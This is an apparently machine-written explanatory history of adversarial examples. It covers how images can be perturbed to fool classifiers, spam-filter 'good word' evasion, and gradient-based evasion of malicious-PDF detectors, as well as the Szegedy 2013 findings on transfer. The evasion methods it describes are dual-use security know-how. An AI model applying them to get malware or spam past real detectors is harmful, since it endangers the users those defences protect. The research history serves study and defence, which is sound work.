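# Adversarial examples: how the research began and how it developed after 2014

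## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed or chosen to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known case is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, had correctly labelled as a panda. They moved each number in the image up or down by 0.007, which on that network's scale is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the network labelled it a gibbon.

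In such an experiment, the attacker changes only the input to a trained model and leaves its parameters as they are. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, distinguishes this from poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training data, and from model theft, where an attacker copies a model by studying its outputs. Researchers have also built adversarial examples for speech recognisers and malware detectors, but Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, found that most publications dealt with recognising objects in images, and much of the field's vocabulary assumes that the input is an image.

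### Images as points in a space

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. A list of $n$ numbers also gives the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space, so every possible image is a point. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with its own label. The border between regions with different labels is a decision boundary. Most attacks start from the point of a real image and search for a nearby point on the wrong side of a boundary.

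Three collections of labelled images supply most of the evidence:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a point in 784 dimensions.
- CIFAR-10 holds small colour pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They measure 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 dimensions.
- ImageNet holds photographs, and its usual version has 1,000 classes. Many networks take these photographs at 224 by 224 pixels in colour, which makes 150,528 dimensions.

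A neural network normally computes a probability for every label and returns the label with the highest one. Engineers train it using a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network is on a given image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over the training images by adjusting the network's parameters in many small steps, using backpropagation to calculate the direction of each step.

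An attacker can use the same calculation for a different purpose. Hold the parameters fixed, treat the pixel values as the things that can vary, and backpropagation gives the input gradient: the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes. Write $g_i$ for the gradient at pixel value $i$ and $\delta_i$ for a small change to that value. Then

$$L(x+\delta,\,y) \approx L(x,\,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i,$$

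where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $L$ the loss. Raising a value where $g_i$ is positive, or lowering one where it is negative, makes the model more wrong. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes the same procedure in terms of an aeroplane: find the direction in picture space in which the probability of "cat" goes up, then push the picture a little that way. The approximation holds only close to $x$, so a single push does not always find the worst change available.

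### The size of a change

The perturbation, $\delta$ in the formula above, is the change added to the original image. In experiments, researchers cap its size at a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon). What the cap allows depends on how size is measured, and researchers mostly use two measures. The L-infinity norm, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the straight-line length of the whole change.

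Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker change each stored value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 may end up between 112 and 128. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, because attacks clip their results to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the full amount at once.

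An L2 budget limits the overall size of the change. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the attacker could change one value by half its range and leave the rest alone, or change all 3,072 values by about 2.3/255 each. Results under the two norms are therefore not comparable, even when the numbers look similar.

The right budget also depends on the images. Goodfellow and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 0.25 on MNIST, roughly eight times 8/255. They justified it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the altered digits easily.

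### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker. In Goodfellow's example, someone trying to get past a face-recognition camera into a secure building needs a targeted attack, because being mistaken for a random stranger would not open the door. An untargeted attacker raises the loss on the true label, while a targeted attacker lowers the loss on the chosen label.

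In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters and any defence, and so can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has limited knowledge of the model and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Black-box access can range from a handful of queries that return only labels to unlimited queries that return every probability. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls cases between white-box and black-box "gray-box".

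Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could do to a deployed system, but researchers usually test defences with white-box attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for this. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow. A defender also cannot count on keeping a method secret, as cryptographers have accepted since the nineteenth century.

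Keeping a model's parameters secret offers limited protection, because adversarial examples transfer between models. An input made to fool one model often fools another, even one with a different design or different training data. *Breaking things is easy* (Papernot and Goodfellow, 2016) describes how an attacker without access to the parameters can exploit this. The attacker sends inputs to the target model and uses its outputs to train a substitute. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradient to compute adversarial examples and submits them to the target. Transfer is unreliable for any single image, but it improves as the substitute imitates the target more closely.

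### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An image $x$ with true label $y$ counts towards robust accuracy only if the model returns $y$ for $x + \delta$ whenever the size of $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$. This includes $\delta = 0$, which leaves the image unaltered, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

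Checking every allowed version of an image is difficult because there are so many. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to $17^{3072}$ versions of a single image, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Trying versions at random helps very little. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so computer scientists expect no method that is always fast.

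So researchers run attacks and count the images that survive. A successful perturbation proves that an image is not robust, but a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and attack A then fools it on 300 of those. Measured robust accuracy is 60%. Attack B fools the model on only 250 images, but 50 of them survived attack A, so 550 images have survived both and the figure drops to 55%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends this approach of counting the best attack for each image separately. Further attacks might lower the figure again but cannot raise it.

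Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and possibly a loose one. Gilmer and colleagues call this a bound "in the wrong direction", because anyone relying on the model wants to know the lowest accuracy it will achieve. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer, a guarantee researchers call certified robustness. Without a proof, the reliability of the measurement depends heavily on how hard the evaluators tried to break the model. Carlini and colleagues ask them to use, at a minimum, an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence being tested.

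### The narrow definition and the broad one

Researchers have never agreed on what the term covers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced it for images that a network got wrong after an imperceptible change. Later authors kept the idea of a small change to a natural image but made it precise in different ways. Serban and colleagues define an adversarial example by the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Carlini and colleagues accept any wrongly labelled image within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The first definition measures how much an attacker must change an image, and the second, which underlies robust accuracy, measures how often an attacker succeeds within $\epsilon$. NIST's 2025 definition also requires the altered input to resemble the original.

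Goodfellow coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, and by 2018 preferred a much broader definition, taken from OpenAI's 2017 post: any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. The input need not be a slightly changed version of an existing image. One of Goodfellow's own examples is an unaltered phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". Goodfellow had looked for a setting that would confuse the model.

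The broad definition differs from the narrow one in two other ways. First, the model's output is compared with the correct answer, and human opinion is only a fallible guide to that answer, since people fall for optical illusions too. Second, the definition includes failed attempts to fool the model. If only successful attacks qualified, a model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could report an improvement.

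The broad definition better describes what attackers might do. For example, a spammer who composes an image from scratch to get past a filter has no "original" to stay close to. Yet almost all the experiments use the narrow definition.

### Why experiments use small perturbations

Researchers limit attackers to small changes mostly for a practical reason. To score a model on an input, someone has to know the right answer. People have already labelled the test images, but an attacker can produce unlimited new ones, and asking a person to judge each one would be slow and expensive. If the attacker may only make a small change to a labelled image, the evaluator can assume that a panda is still a panda and reuse the old label. Goodfellow and colleagues described this in 2014 as replacing the human labeller with a rule that "copies labels from nearby points".

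On this view, perturbations need not be invisible. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that researchers want them to be imperceptible, and argues for making $\epsilon$ as large as possible while the true class stays the same, so that the test covers more of the space. The choice of norm also matters, because it affects how much of the space the test can cover before the true class changes. Excluding the digit 1, the closest two MNIST images of different digits that Goodfellow found by L2 distance were a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved another 4 by an L2 distance of 4.8, and it was still obviously a 4. An L2 budget large enough to include the noisy 4 would also let an attacker turn some 4s into real 9s. Under the L-infinity norm, the noise measures 0.3, which is less than the distance of 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits.

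No norm gets this right for every image. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes nothing that a person would care about, but Gilmer and colleagues observe that for most images it is a large perturbation under any of these measures. The small-perturbation test therefore leaves out many harmless changes that a good classifier should tolerate. Goodfellow calls the test a "toy game" that is useful for basic research because its rules are clear and defenders find it so hard to win. Critics have questioned whether it matches any real security threat.

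### Why the problem drew attention around 2013

For most of the history of machine learning, image classifiers made mistakes so often that an attacker proved little by causing one. Papernot and Goodfellow recall that on tasks such as recognising objects, failure was "the rule, rather than the exception".

That changed quickly. In 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* presented a network, later known as AlexNet, that beat earlier systems on ImageNet by a wide margin. The correct label was still missing from its five best guesses for 18.9% of test images. In lecture slides, Goodfellow (2016) listed tasks on which deep networks had matched people since 2013: recognising objects and faces, reading street addresses and solving the distorted-text puzzles websites use to block bots. These comparisons somewhat overstated the machines' abilities. People do badly on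 some ImageNet classes, such as the dhole, a wild dog that few could name, and the test photographs are tidier than the ones people take with their phones.

Even so, the models had become good enough for a mistake on an easy picture to need explaining. High test accuracy had not revealed the problem, because test images come from the same source as the training images, and accuracy on them measures how a model does on typical inputs. An attacker can choose untypical ones. At the end of 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny, calculated changes could make accurate networks fail, which made the gap between performance on typical inputs and performance under attack hard to dismiss. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that even where a model is more accurate than people on ordinary inputs, an attacker can often reduce its accuracy to the level of random guessing.

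## How were learning systems attacked before deep networks?

Spammers had been exploiting that gap for about a decade by then. Around 2002, email users began to block junk mail with filters that learned from examples which words tend to occur in spam and which in legitimate mail. The filters worked well at first, but spammers soon learned to break up words typical of spam with punctuation and to add words typical of legitimate mail, as *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described. When designers adapted the filters to one trick, spammers switched to another.

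### Evading a linear spam filter

Most of these filters were linear. A linear filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold $T$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \text{block if } \text{score}(x) > T,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ appears in the message and 0 if it does not. In naive Bayes, the most popular method, the weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the word's frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail. If "winner" appears in 12% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, its weight is $\ln 12 \approx 2.5$. If "meeting" appears in 2% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, its weight is $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.6$.

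Suppose the threshold is 2.0 and a spam message contains "winner" (+2.5), "click" (+1.3) and "free" (+1.2). It scores 5.0, so the filter blocks it. The spammer adds "meeting" (−1.6), "attached" (−0.9) and "regards" (−0.7) at the bottom. The score falls to 1.8 and the message goes through, with the sales pitch intact. Because the weights add up, the spammer needs the fewest extra words by starting with those that have the most negative weights, but finding out which words those are is the hard part.

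### How spammers could find the right words

Paul Graham, a programmer who did much to popularise Bayesian spam filters, argued in 2002 that spammers could not find out which words most strongly marked a person's mail as legitimate, because these were the names of friends and the jargon of a job, which differ from one recipient to the next. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free spam filter POPFile, tested this claim and presented two attacks on his filter at the 2004 MIT Spam Conference.

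The first attack added random words to a short spam message. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that it failed, with only 0.04% of the altered messages getting through. The second attack used feedback about which messages arrived. Each message carried a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when the recipient's mail program loads it. Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter on the random words in the messages that had arrived. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this second filter, which Atwood called the "evil" POPFile in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, had found a small set of words that could get spam past the original filter.

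Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical, and mail programs could stop it by not loading remote images. In a 2004 mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker*, he reported looking for good words another way, by collecting uncommon words that appeared near his own email address online. His filter associated about 40% of them only with legitimate mail. This method was less effective than the web bug, but it needed no feedback and targeted the personal vocabulary that Graham had thought safe.

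That year, Dalvi and colleagues modeled the contest mathematically as a game in which the spammer takes a penalty for each change to a message and earns a reward if the message gets through. In one version, the penalty was 1 for each added word and the reward was 20, so it was worth adding up to about 20 words. They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 after the simulated spammer added words.

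Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipates the attack. When a message arrives, the filter considers which spam messages the spammer would have turned into that message and adds up their probabilities. It missed only 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. However, it had a large advantage, because it knew the spammer's costs and strategy while the spammer did not know about the filter. When they let both sides keep adapting, the two never reached a stable state. Words that the spammer added became signs of spam after the filter retrained. The spammer then dropped those words, and after another round of training the filter no longer treated them as signs of spam.

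The spammer in this game also knew every weight in the original filter, an assumption that Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called unrealistic. They asked how much an attacker could learn by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and compared guessing with testing:

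- Random dictionary words made spam look *more* like spam, because so many spammers were already adding random words.
- Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked better. With the best source of words for each filter, fewer than 150 got half of the blocked spam through.
- An attacker who could test messages needed only 30 words to do the same.

The testing method starts from one legitimate message and one spam message. The attacker edits the legitimate message one word at a time to turn it into the spam message, and stops when the filter first blocks it. The result is a message that the filter only just blocks. The attacker then adds each word in a dictionary to that message in turn. Any word that gets the message through the filter is a good word.

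*Adversarial Learning* also proves a result about linear filters with yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present. An attacker can always get past such a filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of queries (test messages) needed to find them grows only polynomially. In experiments, the attacks came within 17% of the minimum more than half the time. Against naive Bayes with a 23,000-word dictionary, a typical attack took 261,000 queries and changed 23 words. The other filter, a maximum-entropy model, let through 31% less spam when not under attack, but a typical attack on it took only 119,000 queries and changed 10 words. It relied more heavily on a few words with large weights, so an attacker who found those words could make fewer changes.

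In 2005, spammers also began to hide their text inside attached pictures, according to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its participants. Filters started using text-recognition software to read the pictures, so spammers covered them in random noise that made the text harder for the software to recognize.

### Sorting the attacks

By 2006 the attacks were varied enough to need a classification. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues supplied one in *Can machine learning be secure?*, and later authors refined it. Its three distinctions, as Biggio and Roli set them out, are:

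- **Influence.** In a causative attack, the attacker can alter the training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker can only choose inputs for a model that has already finished training.
- **Security violation.** An attack on integrity gets a harmful input past the system while everything else works as usual. An attack on availability causes so many errors that legitimate users can no longer rely on the system. Later versions add attacks on privacy, which extract confidential information.
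- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns particular inputs or users, and an indiscriminate attack concerns any of them.

The good-word attack and most adversarial examples are exploratory attacks on integrity, while poisoning is causative. (Graham-Cumming's "Bayesian poisoning" covers both kinds, since spam-filter developers also used the word for adding innocent words to a message.) In this scheme, a "targeted" attack is aimed at a particular person's mail or a particular file, while researchers on deep networks mostly use the word for attacks that aim at a particular wrong label.

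### Following the gradient

Most early attacks targeted linear classifiers, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would be harder to evade. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files using a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM), which can separate two classes with a curved boundary. Their most aggressive attack on it succeeded for 0.025% of the malicious files. Biggio and Roli recall wondering what would happen if someone designed an attack specifically for a nonlinear classifier.

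Šrndić and Laskov joined the group that found out. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) considered any classifier that computes a smooth decision function $g(x)$, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input $x^0$ and solves

$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max},$$

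where $d$ measures how much the input has changed and $d_{\max}$ is the perturbation budget. The attack uses gradient descent. It calculates the direction in which $g$ falls fastest, takes a small step that way, and moves the result back to the edge of the permitted region if it has strayed outside. Then it recalculates the direction and repeats until $g$ stops falling. The attacker keeps going after crossing the boundary, because a defender could catch inputs that only just cross it by adjusting the threshold slightly.

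For a linear classifier, the gradient of $g$ is the list of weights, and it is the same everywhere. Gradient descent then works much like the good-word attack, changing the feature with the most useful weight as far as possible before moving to the next. With a curved boundary, the best direction varies from place to place, so the attack has to keep recalculating it.

Plain descent has a weakness. Training does little to determine $g$ in regions where there are no training examples. The search can wander into such a region and get stuck on a flat stretch where $g$ is still positive. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term and minimised

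$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right).$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are legitimate examples that the attacker has collected. The function $k$ is largest when $x$ is close to $x_i$ and decreases with distance, at a rate set by $h$. The extra term pulls the search towards regions where legitimate examples are dense, with a strength set by $\lambda$. They called this term the mimicry component. With it, the search usually takes a longer route and changes the input more, but it is more likely to end at a point that the classifier treats as legitimate.

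All of this requires knowing $g$. An attacker who knows only the classifier's type and the features it uses can instead run the descent on a surrogate classifier trained on separate data. Papernot and Goodfellow later described a similar substitute model.

#### Handwritten digits and PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the method on MNIST digits, altering an image of a 3 until a classifier labelled it a 7. They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. Without the mimicry term, the label soon changed to 7, although the image looked only faintly like one. Adding the term made the image resemble a mixture of a 3 and a 7. Biggio and Roli later described these as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms, but the 2013 paper specifies a linear SVM trained on 100 images for the digits, and the only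 nonlinear classifiers it attacked were PDF detectors.

The more serious test used detectors of malicious PDFs, which counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. Removing a keyword can break the file, but adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues only allowed keywords to be added. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless ones.

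Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file was almost always enough to evade the linear SVM. The nonlinear SVM was somewhat harder to evade, and neural networks seemed much harder still, but largely because of the search method. The networks' decision function was almost flat far from the boundary, so for many files gradient descent had no slope to follow and could not start. The mimicry term gave the search a direction, and evasion became much more successful.

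Without the mimicry term, attackers who knew less about the target and used a surrogate trained on only 100 files succeeded almost as often as attackers with full knowledge.

### The dispute over who came first

Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper on deep networks at the end of the same year. Later papers increasingly treated it as the start of the subject. Biggio and Roli objected, calling the belief that the field began in 2014 the "primary misconception". They trace the field to the spam papers of 2004 and point to a series of specialist workshops from 2007 onwards. They also argue that deep-learning researchers rediscovered known techniques, including surrogate classifiers and repeated gradient steps in which the input is moved back into the permitted region whenever it leaves. Both are in the 2013 evasion paper.

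In 2018 Goodfellow, a co-author of the Szegedy paper, called the two discoveries concurrent. He acknowledged that Biggio and colleagues published first, but said his own earliest written record of Szegedy's work was a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep-learning researcher. The e-mail is good evidence that Szegedy did not get the idea from the 2013 evasion paper, but it does not establish who thought of it first, since Biggio and colleagues must also have started work before they published. Biggio and Roli also call it a "parallel discovery", so the two sides disagree more about how much credit the previous decade's work deserves than about the events of 2013.

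Goodfellow says that Szegedy and colleagues were the first to observe transfer, while Biggio and Roli say that the first experiment on it was in the 2013 evasion paper. The publication dates favor Biggio and Roli, at least for transfer between classifiers of the same type trained on different data.

They are also right that the basic attack was older. Before the Szegedy paper appeared, researchers had published attacks that altered inputs to evade a trained classifier, used gradients to choose the changes, and worked on neural networks. But that work gave little reason to expect what Szegedy and colleagues found. It is not very surprising that a filter which counts words fails when someone adds the right words, and anyone who opens the message can see the added words. Biggio and colleagues also did not claim that their altered digits looked unchanged.

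Biggio and colleagues wanted to know how badly a security system could fail, so they limited how much an input could change and looked for the change within that limit that pushed the classifier furthest towards the wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's label for it. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected the object or its background to change noticeably. Instead, accurate image classifiers gave wrong answers after changes that people could barely see.

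## What did the 2013 paper on neural networks find?

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, found adversarial examples in 2011 but left the result unpublished for almost two years, he recalled in an interview with Scale AI, a data-labelling company. He and his manager had planned a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he never wrote it. Then Wojciech Zaremba of New York University proposed a joint paper on various odd properties of neural networks. Some of the other contributors dropped out, leaving a paper mostly about adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues posted it on 21 December 2013 and presented it the next year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It was the runner-up for ICLR's first Test of Time award, which recognises papers from the conference's earliest years that had lasting impact (ICLR, 2024).

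### Single units and random directions

One of the paper's two findings is about what the units in a network detect, and has little to do with attacks. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, and each number is the output of one unit. Researchers often tried to work out what a unit detects by collecting the images that produced its highest outputs. If those images all showed white flowers, the unit seemed to detect white flowers.

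Szegedy and colleagues compared individual units with random directions in a layer's space of outputs. For each random direction, they multiplied the outputs of all the units in the layer by random weights, added up the results, and collected the images with the highest totals. In a network trained on MNIST and in AlexNet, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a single unit. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of outputs and that individual units have no special status.

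The evidence came from people looking at small groups of pictures and seeing a theme. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, objected to this evidence in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*. He pointed out that people are very good at finding themes in random material, and that in one experiment they had read meanings such as "related to motel service" into random lists of words. He asked how much meaning people would find in an equally large set of images picked at random. Without that comparison, the result is a good reason to doubt that single units are special, but a weaker reason to think that random directions mean anything.

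### Searching for the smallest change

The other finding was that barely visible changes to a picture can make a neural network assign it to a different class. According to the lecture notes *What are adversarial examples?*, when Szegedy first used gradients to push a picture towards another class, the result looked so much like the original that anyone trying this would suspect a bug.

The finding was surprising because researchers assumed that if a good classifier got an image right, it would at least get nearly identical images right too. They thought the hard part of vision was recognising the same object from a new angle or in new light, which changes nearly every pixel.

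Szegedy and colleagues stated the search as an optimisation problem. Take an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$, and a wrong label $t$ that the attacker wants. Then solve

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=t \;\text{ and }\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier return a chosen label $t$, while keeping every pixel value in the valid range. It calls the resulting images "adversarial examples", Goodfellow's term, although in places it also uses "adversarial negatives".

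Solving this exactly is hard. A label does not change gradually, so for most small changes $f(x+\delta)$ stays the same and gives the search no slope to follow. They therefore replaced the condition on the label with the loss, which does change gradually:

$$\min_\delta \; c\,\|\delta\|_2 + L(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

Here $L(x+\delta, t)$ is the loss on the chosen label, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily distortion is penalized. If $c$ is very large, the image barely changes and the label stays the same. If $c$ is very small, the label changes but the image may be more distorted than necessary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, describes the procedure as solving the problem for several values of $c$ and looking for the one that gives the closest adversarial example. The 2013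 paper's wording is confusing because it specifies the "minimum" $c$, and lowering $c$ reduces the penalty on distortion.

The researchers did this minimisation for each value of $c$ with an existing algorithm called box-constrained L-BFGS. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. L-BFGS also compares the slopes at its last few points to estimate how the surface curves, which helps it choose the direction and length of its next step. Storing the full curvature for a 150,528-dimensional image would take about 23 billion numbers, so the algorithm stores only a few recent steps. "Box-constrained" means it keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1.

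This method would find the smallest possible change if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate hollows). A neural network's loss is not convex, so the method may miss a smaller change that would also work. The distortions reported in the paper are therefore upper bounds on the smallest ones needed, and the networks may have been even more fragile than they appeared.

### Ostriches and unreadable digits

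Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as $\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt{n}$, the square root of the average squared change across an image's $n$ pixel values. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ makes distortion comparable between images of different sizes.

The researchers made AlexNet label a variety of photographs, including one of a school bus, as "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. They had to magnify the changes ten times to make them visible in print. They said they had picked the published examples at random, which makes the examples much stronger evidence than a few hand-picked failures would have been.

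The researchers also attacked a network with about a billion parameters that had learned its features from some ten million unlabelled YouTube images. They trained a simple car detector on those features, and small changes to the images made it miss cars it had recognised. So the weakness did not depend on training the whole network with labels.

The MNIST experiments covered six models: three linear classifiers, two networks with two hidden layers each, and one classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its input. The search reduced every model's accuracy to zero. The more accurate models were not reliably harder to fool. It took an average distortion of 0.058 to fool a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and a test error of 1.6%, and 0.062 to fool a linear classifier with a test error of 7.4%. The largest average distortion, 0.14, was for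 a linear classifier whose training had penalised large weights so heavily that it misread 20% of ordinary test digits.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues complained that many people had taken the findings as a flaw specific to deep networks, even though linear classifiers have the same problem. Starting from that observation, they argued that deep networks fail because they behave too linearly.

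Random noise did far less damage than adversarial distortion, because the direction of the change mattered much more than its size. The network got every digit wrong in one set with an adversarial distortion of 0.063. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, to another set. People could hardly read these digits, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Shalizi's notes give the noise level as 0.1, but that must be a mistake, because noise of 0.1 had almost no effect on networks with hidden layers in the paper's other experiments.

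The altered digits are weaker evidence of invisible changes than the altered photographs. Their distortion of 0.063 is nearly ten times the figure for AlexNet. Over 784 pixels, it amounts to an L2 distance of about 1.8, which is more than 60% of the distance between the closest 4 and 9 that Goodfellow later found in MNIST (2.83). People could still read the altered digits easily.

### Do other networks make the same mistakes?

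These results might have come from accidental irregularities in each network's decision boundary, caused by the random starting weights and the particular sample of training images. A search with full access to the network would find such irregularities. If that were the explanation, a perturbation made for one network should affect another about as much as random noise does.

Szegedy and colleagues first tested this by feeding each MNIST model the adversarial examples they had made for the others. Examples made for the network with two layers of 200 units fooled the one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise fooled neither, even with a larger distortion of 0.1. The autoencoder model was the most resistant, misclassifying only 2% to 3% of the examples made for either of these networks.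 But all the models had learned from the same 60,000 digits, so the shared mistakes could have come from quirks of that training set.

They then split the training digits into two halves of 30,000 with no image in common, and trained three networks:

- Network A had two hidden layers of 100 units and learned from the first half.
- Network B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units and also learned from the first half.
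- Network C had the same design as A but learned from the second half.

Each network misread about 2% of unaltered test digits. The table gives the networks' error rates on altered digits. For the amplified rows, Szegedy and colleagues kept the direction of each perturbation and enlarged it until the distortion was 0.1.

| Change to the test digits | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
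| Made for A, distortion about 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B, about 0.06 | 6.3% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C, about 0.06 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, amplified to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, amplified to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, amplified to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

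At their original size, the perturbations transferred from A to C, but the effect was small. C misread 5.9% of the altered digits, compared with 2.1% of unaltered digits and 2.4% of those with random noise. The amplified perturbations are much stronger evidence of transfer, because C misread 43% of those digits, about 16 times its error rate under random noise of the same size.

C was trained separately from A, on none of the same images. If A's perturbations had worked only because of accidents in A's training, we would not expect them to hurt C more than noise did. The two networks must have learned something similar that made them vulnerable in similar directions. The fact that A and C have the same number of units cannot fully explain this, since B's perturbations also hurt C. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the structure of the blind spots is connected to the distribution of the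 data "in a non-obvious way".

The training images mattered a great deal, since A's amplified perturbations fooled B, which had learned from the same half, 98% of the time. A distortion of 0.1 on MNIST is an L2 distance of 2.8, almost exactly the gap between that closest 4 and 9, so some of the amplified digits may have become ambiguous to people too. That could explain some of the 43% that C got wrong, though probably not most of them.

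If the mistakes were systematic, correcting them might make a network better in general. Szegedy and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data of a small MNIST network and reported a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for ordinary training. However, the L-BFGS search was too slow to use on a large scale.

### How much can a network magnify a small change?

The paper also offers a calculation of how a tiny change at the input could become a large one at the output. Suppose that layer $k$ never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of $B_k$. Mathematicians call such a factor a Lipschitz constant. If $\phi(x)$ is the output of the last layer of an eight-layer network, then

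$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\| \;\le\; B_1 B_2 \cdots B_8 \,\|\delta\|.$$

The main layers of AlexNet multiply their input by a matrix of weights, add constants, and replace negative results with zero. Only the multiplication can increase the distance between two inputs, because adding the same constants to both leaves the distance unchanged and replacing negative numbers with zero cannot increase it. A matrix can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of its largest singular value, which a computer can calculate from the weights, so this value serves as $B_k$.

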